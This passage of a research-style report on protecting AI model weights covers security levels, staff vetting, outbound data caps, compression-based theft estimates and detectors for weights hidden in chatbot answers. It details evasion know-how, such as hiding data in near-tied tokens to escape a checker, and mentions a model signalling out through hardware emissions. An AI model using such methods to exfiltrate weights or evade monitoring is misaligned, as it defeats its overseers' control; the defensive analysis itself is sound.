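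Pooling opinions cancels out some individual errors but not the ones that everybody shares. People who estimate the success of secret operations may never find out whether they were right, unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day. Nobody has checked these scores against a representative set of attempts, including the failures, and probably nobody outside an intelligence agency could. Large differences between scores are therefore more believable than the percentages themselves. For example, it is plausible that a state would find bribery easier than an armed raid, but it is much harder to know whether bribery works 65% or 85% of the time.

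The scores are also from 2024, before AI models gained the hacking abilities they have in 2026. The researchers marked seven attacks as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password guessing and the five attacks specific to AI. They did not mark finding zero-days, although AI can now help with that too.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, applies much the same framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These *algorithmic insights* include model architectures, training methods and ways to run a finished model more efficiently. They are valuable because they save computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

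An attacker who steals weights gets one model that works immediately, while one who steals a better training method can use it on every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. Such insights are therefore worth most to states with strong AI industries, although a state without one could sell or trade what it stole.

A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Some of the most valuable ideas can also be stated briefly. Participants at the researchers' workshop said that an overheard phone call could leak something like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

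Spying methods that are far too slow for stealing weights can work well for stealing ideas. A photograph of a whiteboard might be enough. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of the slight vibrations it caused in everyday objects, such as a crisp packet.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Three of the new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Another is *elicitation*, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation so that a researcher gives away secrets without noticing. The other two are leaks by former employees and poisoned training data that makes a model reveal secrets later.

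The experts considered human intelligence operations the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Linwei Ding's theft of Google's chip secrets fits the experts' emphasis on people.

Both studies use scores from 1 to 5, but the scores are probably not comparable. The later study combined experts' yes-or-no answers and converted them to the five-point scale, so a high score there seems to mean that most experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed.

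The experts' opinions also depended on their backgrounds. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. A panel with a different mix of backgrounds might have given different advice.

The main defence they recommend is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing up secrets so that no one person knows them all. In the simplest version, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Stricter versions give each project its own access list and then its own encryption, so that a spy who gets hired sees only one part of the work. The strictest version keeps the most sensitive projects in separate, isolated buildings and bans staff from working remotely or on more than one of these projects. It also restricts staff travel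 and provides living quarters on site.

Strict secrecy measures conflict with how AI research works, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security requires such measures and that they have serious drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. That depends partly on how long an idea would stay secret anyway, since rivals often discover the same things independently. Isolated buildings take years to plan and build, so a company could not finish them in time to protect an idea that its competitors will probably have within months.

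## Security levels and the measures each one requires

RAND pairs each of its five classes of attacker with a *security level*, the protection a company needs to stop that class. The levels range from SL1, which should stop the amateurs of OC1, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority state operations of OC5. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

The researchers used their attack scores to decide which measures each level requires. A defence against a particular attack is first required at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of carrying out that attack. For example, only state operations pass this threshold for side-channel attacks, so side-channel protection starts at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts' help. They offer the result as a rough benchmark that a company could match by other means.

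RAND makes a weaker claim for the highest security level than for the lowest. It says an SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it is designed to withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the company keeps the weights | Security staff | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud storage, encrypted | Possibly one person | No number given |
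| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Only on servers | A qualified team on call day and night | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | Two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary state operations | On physically separate machines with few connections | About 100 people | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | On an isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices | A further team that hunts for zero-days | 8 |

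### What each level adds

SL1 is ordinary office security. Staff with sensitive access log in with a password and a second proof of identity, which may be a text message. The company encrypts the weights, records who opens them and installs software updates within two weeks, or a month where that is difficult. The server Iran's hackers used to enter Albania's network would not have met even this level. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them.

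At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers, not laptops. It encrypts them and stores the decryption keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases a key only to someone who proves their identity. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the decryption key. Staff log in with a physical security key instead of a code sent by text message. The company also tracks every copy of the weights and hires outsiders to try to break in.

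SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. The whole development team may have access to the weights, and any member could misuse that access.

SL3 is meant to stop people who already have a login, such as a dishonest engineer. RAND would let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. Staff can go through a program that the security team has checked, run their own code on a machine that releases very little data (at most 100 people), or work on an isolated computer in a room where they can't bring storage devices (at most 50). Only 20 people may copy the weights.

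Checking such a program is harder than it sounds because small outputs add up. A program that returns one weight per request would leak a trillion weights in under 12 days at a million requests a second.

Making a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Any change to sensitive code requires at least two approvals. If 100 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of working for a foreign state, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If copying takes two people, a theft requires at least two spies among the 100, and the chance of that is 26%. With 20 people, these chances fall to 18% and 1.7%.

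Cutting the number of people with access and requiring two of them to approve a request therefore work much better together than separately. The real odds are probably worse than these, because a state that has recruited one employee can ask that employee who else might help, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it.

SL3 companies also run background checks on all employees and repeat them every six months for those with access to the weights. They train staff to report odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of stealing data. The report found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though some of those people may have seen it as worrying only in hindsight.

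An attacker with a stock of zero-days can change what a program does, so at SL4 RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules and has the company build them into hardware. Requests reach the weights through purpose-built chips that can perform only a few simple operations. A cable with a fixed capacity limits how much data can leave. Confidential computing keeps the weights hidden from the machine's operator. A one-way link carries the records of each request to a separate network, where an intruder can't erase them. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and may fill USB ports with glue.

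At SL4, the security team can also veto product decisions, and at least ten of its members have direct experience of state hacking. The company vets its investors in case one of them presses for access on a government's behalf. It tests the weights' isolation by placing software beside them that repeatedly tries to copy itself to the internet.

RAND suspects that a standard cloud service could not meet SL4. Popular machine-learning software would probably also fail the SL4 security review, because it relies on so many other packages. A company would have to secure all of those packages or write its own replacement for the software.

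At SL5, weights that are not being used to serve users stay on a network with no outside connection. Data rarely leaves this network, and only after several people approve and on devices with far too little storage to hold the weights. Armed guards protect the rooms and nobody works in them alone. Staff regularly check the equipment for drill holes and swapped cables. RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret intelligence material.

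A model that serves customers can't be completely isolated. For such models, RAND proposes a device based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that can use a secret key but cannot reveal it. The AI version would store the weights and use them to answer requests, but have no function for exporting them. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device of this kind for AI.

### One request at SL2 and SL4

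Suppose a researcher wants to read some of the weights to find out why a model makes a mistake. At SL2, she connects from the company's internal network, types her password and touches her security key. The server checks that she belongs to the development team. The key management system then releases the decryption key, the server decrypts the weights and her program reads them. A log that nobody can edit records what she did.

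Her program could just as easily have read all the weights. Company rules forbid her to save them to her laptop, and the security team searches the network for stray copies, but both measures apply only once she can read the file. A hacker who controls her computer can wait for her to touch the key and then do anything she could.

At SL4, an employee cannot read the model's weights from her desk. Her requests go to a purpose-built chip that lets her run the model, and perhaps train it further, but has no command for reading weights. When she asks the model a question, the machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area, runs only code that the company has approved in advance, and sends back the answer.

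An employee who needs a new kind of access has to propose a change to the code that handles requests. At least two people must approve the change, the security team reviews it, and it waits at least 24 hours so that others can object. Without the wait, a hacker who had taken over two employees' accounts could propose and approve a change overnight.

An employee could also go to the weights in person. She would have to leave her phone outside, and guards would record her entry on paper and on a computer. She would need further approval to get in, even if one colleague came with her. A hacker who controlled her laptop could not enter this way, so a foreign state would have to recruit her, and probably others too.

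### Layers and shared weaknesses

RAND uses *layer* to mean a defence that should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated all the others. A company's testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

Using several independent layers of defense helps because they rarely all fail together. Suppose an attacker gets past each layer 30% of the time. The attacker would get past two layers 9% of the time (0.3²), four layers 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), and eight layers 0.007% of the time, or about once in 15,000 operations. A better attacker who beats each layer 60% of the time would get past two layers in 36% of operations, which is why RAND asks for more layers at the higher security levels.

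These results depend on the layers failing independently. If one administrator account can switch off every layer, and the attacker has a 2% chance of stealing it, the chance of a complete failure becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3ⁿ, where *n* is the number of layers. All the percentages are illustrative, since RAND gives none.

| Layers | Each fails 30% of the time | Each fails 60% of the time | Each fails 30% of the time, plus a 2% chance of losing a shared account |
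|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 9% | 36% | 10.8% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.8% | 13% | 2.8% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.007% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

With the shared account, eight layers fail about 300 times as often as they would without it. Going from four layers to eight lowers the risk only from 2.8% to 2.0%. The company could lower it further, to 1.8%, by keeping four layers and halving the chance of losing the account to an attacker. It would be better still to split the account's powers among several people so that no single login controls everything.

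The hackers in Albania did something similar with their administrator access to the government's monitoring system. Other shared weaknesses are harder to see. Two security products may contain the same free software package, and the same technician may maintain both.

### Disagreements over what works and what it costs

RAND's experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about the basics at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever much hinder a top-priority state operation.

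The first view is hard to accept, because SL3 does little against some of the methods that only states are likely to use, such as armed raids and recording a computer's radio emissions. Past breaches give the second view some support. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

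But these examples probably make defence look more hopeless than it is, because outsiders hear about the secrets that agencies lose and rarely about those they keep. Even a beatable defence makes theft much less likely if it forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's restricted programs ease this conflict by letting many people use a model whose weights only a few can read. But popular software for debugging and for *interpretability* research, the study of what happens inside a model, needs to read the weights in full, which breaks the SL3 rules. Some people trying to make models safer would therefore lose their usual tools.

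SL4 would also slow down research. A researcher who needs ten attempts to get a change to the request-handling code right would spend at least ten days waiting, for work that might otherwise take an afternoon. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of what such measures cost, and the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture were the most controversial.

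Even supporters of SL5 accept that it would place a heavy burden on companies. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, argued that the strict compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. American security clearances also take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are not US citizens, and few want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Thiergart concluded that companies should adapt government methods where possible and otherwise invent new ones.

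Neither Thiergart nor RAND quantifies the lost productivity. A company would probably accept SL5 if it slowed research by 5% but not by 50%, so it would be worth having a few research teams try the strict rules for some months and comparing their output with that of similar teams.

The experts also disagreed about which measures matter most, which makes it hard for a company that can't afford everything to decide what to buy first. Many thought *honeypots* are ineffective. These are decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. The experts agreed that well-run basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its network, is important, and that confidential computing is the next step.

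### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from government security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, formed in March 2025 to make SL5 possible. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and sets out 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families. It is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. According to NIST, the standards agency that publishes the catalogue, an overlay selects controls, adapts them to a particular use and fills in details that the catalogue leaves open. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to approve certain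 actions, but each organisation chooses which actions. The draft specifies operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them.

NIST is also writing overlays for AI, but for more ordinary systems. In its draft on predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumed that a security failure would have a moderate impact, the middle of the government's three grades.

The SL5 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so it concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff. A company can change its password rules quickly, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre. Chip-makers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for them after the chip is on sale must wait for a later chip. Vetting and training staff for the most sensitive jobs also takes time.

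Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Such a company would get most of a model's value from internal use, so cutting the model off from the internet is more realistic than it would be for a public chatbot. The SL5 network they describe has no external connections, though it can link several of the company's own sites.

Isolated areas of the network, called *weight enclaves*, hold the weights. Machines there run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Experiments designed by an AI model run elsewhere on the network, in a confined environment. The rules must also cover combinations of programs, because several steps that are harmless on their own can together copy the weights.

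Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and any data above its outbound limit has to leave on an encrypted drive. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, since the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange of drives.

Data sent between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data. A spy with access to both devices could defeat this protection, and even two devices may not be enough to secure a long-distance link against a state.

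Some of the draft's most detailed controls are physical. People enter a protected area through a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. At least two authorised people must always be present, and everyone else needs an escort. The racks that hold the weights need enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. These are meant to block side channels and to stop an advanced model from sending messages out through its hardware's emissions.

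The draft sets five levels of staff clearance according to how much access a job gives. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's background form, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. People at the third level and above must report foreign contacts. Those at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their references. A private employer can't search intelligence files, so the researchers think companies may need the government's help to find spies.

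The main change since 2024 is that a plan for SL5 now exists. The draft does not show that anyone can reach SL5, and it acknowledges that the AI chips on sale do not meet its requirements. It currently allows a company's own security chief to certify the company's buildings, but leaves open whether that should be allowed. People from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft. They know what researchers need every day, but their employers would benefit from a less demanding standard.

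The target date has not come closer. In May 2025 Thiergart said that American companies were not on track for SL5, and hoped to make it available within three years, which is at the early end of the draft's range. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 sooner, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The proposal goes beyond RAND's 2024 study, which Nevo led, by including tampering and sabotage as well as theft.

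### Measures against tampering and sabotage

RAND's five levels concern only theft, but some of their measures also protect against tampering. From SL3 upwards, a company keeps a locked reference copy, called a *gold image*, of the software that guards the weights, and frequently compares its machines with that copy. A difference may mean an intruder has changed something. RAND notes that companies could check other software in the same way. They could also check a finished model's weights, but this would not reveal tampering during training, because there is no correct version of an unfinished model to compare it with.

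Requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code makes it harder for an insider to plant a backdoor, and SL4's 24-hour wait gives colleagues a chance to spot one. Isolating the network blocks a wiper launched over the internet, as in Albania, but not one carried in on a USB device.

Isolation also does little against poisoned training data, because the company brings the data in itself. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of draft NIST guidance, quotes advice that data centres should sometimes use air-gapping to keep training data untainted. Air-gapping prevents tampering after the data arrives, but not before. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until automatic screening clears it, and to have people review anything it flags. They admit that no known method reliably catches poisoned data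 from a skilled attacker.

Other measures do nothing against sabotage or even make it easier. Encryption hides a file's contents, but a wiper can still overwrite the file. At SL5, RAND also recommends that companies keep no spare keys and have no way to recover a lost one, since an attacker could exploit any recovery system. If a key is lost, the data it protected is lost permanently, so a saboteur could do as much damage by destroying a 256-bit key as by wiping terabytes of weights.

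Storing the weights in a few central places, as RAND advises, also gives a saboteur fewer places to attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres used to train leading models as an unprecedented concentration of value.

Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting if two countries are close to automating AI research at the same time, because a delay of weeks or even days might decide which of them leads. The draft standard is therefore meant to keep models intact and available as well as secret, but its ten families of controls do not include contingency planning, the part of the government catalogue that covers backups. The full version will build on existing government requirements that cover contingency planning, but companies should not wait for it before making offline backups.

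## Calculations and experiments on limiting outbound data

A hacker who reaches a model's weights still has to get them out, and the weights are far larger than the text a chatbot sends its users. A user who reads ten pages of answers a day receives about 30 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, as much as 67 million of those users receive in a day. An *outbound data limit* exploits this difference by capping how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the cap is close to what legitimate work requires, a thief needs months or years to take the whole file, which gives defenders time to notice.

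The cap can be tight on a research cluster that serves no customers, but not on servers that answer the public. If 100 million users each read ten pages a day, the service sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, which is more data than the whole model contains. The company therefore also has to inspect its traffic and block anything that doesn't look like an answer. A thief then has to use *steganography*, hiding the data inside something that looks ordinary, such as a chatbot's reply.

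The cap also has to cover all the servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fast theft in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is only 200 megabytes per server.

RAND's experts disagreed about how useful such limits are. Much depends on how far a thief can shrink the weights first.

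### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing data) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were among more than 100 security measures, many of which followed established practice at other organisations. In its fuller report, Anthropic described the data limits as more unusual and experimental. The company's systems can block outgoing traffic that looks abnormal.

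Anthropic expected the limits to eventually make it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed, even for someone who had badly compromised its systems, but it did not claim they were already tight enough. It also saw them as preparation for moving the weights to air-gapped networks if that became necessary. As a side benefit, the work required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. A company that has never measured its outgoing traffic would struggle to tell a theft from a routine backup.

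In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* listed limits on outbound data first among ten notable protections for the company's weights. The report said only that the limits make large thefts slower and easier to detect, and that Anthropic's protections were not meant to stop states with advanced methods. The limits were still on the list in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which ones.

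None of these descriptions gives the size of the cap. Secrecy makes sense, since a thief who knew the number could stay just below it, but it also keeps outsiders from working out how long a theft from Anthropic would take.

### How long a theft would take

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) gives a formula for this. In its scenario, a hacker already controls a server with unencrypted weights and has opened fake customer accounts to receive the hidden data.

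days needed = compressed size ÷ covert data per day

The amount of covert data sent per day is the amount of data each account receives per day, times the number of accounts, times the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper's printed formula multiplies the model's size by a compression ratio, which must be a fraction, such as 1/32, to give the compressed size.

If defenders have the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, then

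chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − *p*)^days

Suppose a thief can smuggle out 1 gigabyte a day.

| | 2 terabytes, uncompressed | 125 gigabytes, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 2,000 | 125 |
| Thief's chance if *p* is 1% | about 2 in a billion | 28% |
| Thief's chance if *p* is 0.1% | 14% | 88% |

Compression makes the theft plausible by cutting the time it takes from 2,000 days, or five and a half years, to 125 days. After five and a half years the stolen model would be badly out of date, but after 125 days it might still be better than anything a state could download for free. State hackers can also stay hidden for that long. Iranian hackers spent 14 months in Albania's network before they attacked.

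Brown and colleagues applied the formula to a model with 1.8 trillion weights, chosen to roughly match GPT-4. They allowed the thief up to 200,000 fake accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and let up to a tenth of each answer carry hidden data. These are the resulting times at those limits.

| What the average user receives each day | Covert data per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
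|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 gigabytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 31 gigabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 607 gigabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 23 terabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding a single image a day to the outbound data the cap must allow helps a thief more than compressing the weights 32-fold does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that run the language model from those that send out images and audio, so that the cap on the language model's servers only has to leave room for text.

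A thief would find it hard to run 200,000 fake accounts, but could use fewer, busier ones. The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes, that would be 12 gigabytes of text a day. If a tenth of that text were hidden data, it could carry 1.2 gigabytes of weights, so a state could plausibly steal 1 gigabyte a day.

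The chance of detection is the least certain part of the calculation. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1% a day but call the value "highly situational", and the table above shows how much a different value changes the answer. They also acknowledge that their model ignores that sending more data each day may make a thief easier to notice. If the daily risk rises in proportion to the data sent, going slowly gains the thief almost nothing, because halving the daily risk doubles the number of days the theft takes. Compression still helps the thief because it reduces the total amount of data to send.

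Constant odds of detection also imply that a long enough theft almost always fails. But if there is a 10% chance that the defenders' monitoring can't detect the thief's channel at all, the thief has at least a 10% chance of success however long the theft takes.

Brown and colleagues also leave out anyone on site who could copy the weights to a portable drive, which a cap on network traffic would not prevent.

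### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run. The compressed model must still answer users quickly and well, which in practice limits high-quality compression to about fourfold. A thief can accept a copy that barely works at first if some retraining can repair it.

To compress a model this way, Brown and colleagues split each layer's weights into small groups. A program sorts similar groups into clusters and builds a codebook with one typical group per cluster. It then replaces each group with the number of the nearest codebook entry. The program compresses the leftover errors in the same way, up to four times, and stores a scaling factor for each group. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model further.

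The researchers tested two small Chinese open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Uncompressed | Light compression | Medium compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 55.5% (2.03 bits per weight) | 54.9% (1.15 bits) | 48.4% (0.58 bits) |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 65.5% (3.01 bits) | 61.2% (2.26 bits) | 48.5% (1.5 bits) |

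The best result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits per weight. Repairing it took about a billion tokens of retraining, roughly 0.01% of the original training text, so a state could easily afford this. When the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the retraining did not simply teach the model the answers again.

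The paper rounds its compression up to 16-fold, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is 14-fold. At that rate, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take 144 days, and with a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected would fall from 28% to 24%. The compressed model was also worse at predicting ordinary web text. It typically gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original model did, a loss that hardly shows in the knowledge test results.

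The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight and scoring below the uncompressed smaller model. A thief would have done better to steal the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which scored higher and took up about a sixth of the space. Brown and colleagues stress that their method beat AQLM, a leading compression method, by 14.5 points at this level, but the two were practically equal at 3 bits. A thief also cares more about how the copy compares with the original than about how one compression method compares with another.

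The larger model was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller one, which may explain much of the damage. The experiment doesn't show whether longer retraining would have worked.

The paper's most alarming figure is 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. At that ratio, 2 terabytes would shrink to 12.5 gigabytes, which a thief could smuggle out in less than two weeks at 1 gigabyte a day. But the researchers measured only the average difference between the compressed weights and the originals. They lacked the computing resources to test what the compressed model could do.

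Weight error is a poor substitute for such a test. The weights in large models tend to be smaller numbers, so the same proportional damage produces a smaller error. Replacing all of a model's weights with zeros might also produce a low error, but the model would be useless. The result for the only larger model the researchers tested for ability is evidence against their claim that larger models are easier to compress, though the claim may still be right.

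Nobody seems to have published a test on a model near the size of the leading ones, so 14-fold compression with little loss is a reasonable worry for defenders but unproven at that scale. The reduction also depends on how the model is already stored. If a company stores its model at 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only 3.5-fold, though the file was smaller to begin with.

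The thief also has to compress the weights on the victim's machines, where the extra computation might raise an alarm. But Brown and colleagues point out that a careful thief could compress and send the weights in small pieces.

### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights themselves.

The first makes the weights harder to compress. Compression works by finding patterns, so the researchers trained a small Qwen model further while penalising similarities between the rows of its weight tables. This made the compressed weights 3–10% larger. A 125-day theft would then take 129 to 138 days, which seems too small a delay to justify the extra training.

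The second defence, an idea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, keeps changing the weights while the theft is under way. Some parts of a model depend only on the product of two tables of weights. The company can change both tables so that the changes cancel out, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. The model still gives the same answers, but pieces stolen before a change no longer fit with pieces stolen after it.

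However, because the product never changes, the thief can also use it to calculate a standard version of both tables and convert every stolen piece to that version. The researchers tried part of this counterattack on one layer of a Qwen model, and a few dozen steps of training made the layer useful again. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still make the thief do some extra work. Adding random noise to the weights raised the thief's errors by nearly 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test by 6%, and a skilled thief could probably filter out the noise.

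The third defence is a *forensic watermark* that records in the weights where and when a copy was made. The company can use it to find out which server leaked, but not to prevent a theft. The researchers spread a 128-bit message over many weights in one layer, with extra bits to correct errors. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip. They could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

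They consider this the most attractive of the three because it is cheap and seems to work. That is probably true for leaks like the one at Mistral, where somebody posted the weights and the company could examine them. It is much less useful against a state, because the company needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark, and an intelligence service that keeps the model for its own hackers will not release one.

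The watermark may not survive deliberate attempts to remove it either, and Brown and colleagues did not test any. A thief who compressed the model with Brown and colleagues' own method would blur the small changes that carry the message, then retrain the model on about 800 times as much text as in the watermark test.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

A company can also make it harder to hide data in answers by checking the server's choice of tokens. The server uses random numbers to choose each token according to the model's probabilities. These numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value from which a computer always produces the same sequence. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen. If a hacked server writes "large" instead of "big" to send a 1, a second computer can repeat the calculation and detect the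 change.

Rinberg and colleagues propose that the company log every prompt, answer and seed, and that a separate, well-protected server check a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time.

Checking a small sample of outbound messages can be enough to find hidden data. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per message, sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carry hidden data, checking 100,000 (0.02% of the total) would catch about 1,000.

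Honest answers don't always match the recalculation, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens could change in this way, which lets a thief hide a little data. The thief can send at most one bit where the checker would accept two tokens, and nothing where it would accept only one. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on how much data a thief can send, by any method, using only tokens the checker accepts.

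Rinberg and colleagues measured this ceiling on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends a terabyte a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as under 1% in its abstract and 0.01% elsewhere.

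The 200-day estimate is for uncompressed weights. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take less than two weeks. But the estimate assumes that the thief collects every answer the service sends and uses all the available capacity. A thief who sees only the answers sent to fake accounts would need far longer.

The scheme also depends on the attacker being unable to tamper with the checker or its logs. A state that can take over the servers that answer users may be able to take over the checking server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checker on separate machines that are disconnected most of the time, which is feasible because it doesn't have to work in real time. They also assume that the thief can't predict which answers the company will check and has no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of replies.

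### Leaks too slow to notice

Deciding when to raise the alarm has proved difficult. In October 2026, a follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the 2025 rule for spotting dangerous tokens. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also contributed to the earlier study. The rule counts a token as dangerous if it is unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top few choices. The researchers raised an alarm at the first such token.

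When the thief didn't know the seed, this rule missed every attack on all four models tested. It also raised an alarm on every stream of honest answers. The thief always chose from the model's top few tokens, so none of its choices counted as dangerous, while rounding differences in honest answers occasionally produced a token that did. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left each company to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the test doesn't refute their whole scheme, but it shows that the scheme needs a better alarm before anyone can rely on it.

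Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps a running score, starting at 1. The score rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and falls otherwise. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. The researchers calibrated the system on 250 honest answers from each model and proved that the chance of it ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%. The proof holds only while users' prompts, the model and its software stay like those used in calibration, so a company would have to recalibrate after changes.

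This method caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens where two choices are nearly tied and a mismatch could easily occur without tampering. With Qwen3-32B, the method typically caught such a thief after 85 answers when they leaked 0.026 bits per token. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the thief within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because mismatches without tampering are more common on that model and make the thief's changes harder to distinguish.

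A leak of 0.03 bits per token is far too slow to steal weights through fake accounts. A thief with 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, would get about 5 megabytes a day. Even after 16-fold compression, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take nearly 70 years.

At the same rate, however, a 256-bit decryption key would fit into about 13 pages of text, which a single account could receive in two days. A spy who already had an encrypted backup of the weights, perhaps on a stolen drive, could then decrypt it.

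## Experiments on protecting weights inside the hardware

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but chips can't run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. The weights therefore must be decrypted inside the machine while the model runs, and anyone who fully controls an ordinary server can read them.

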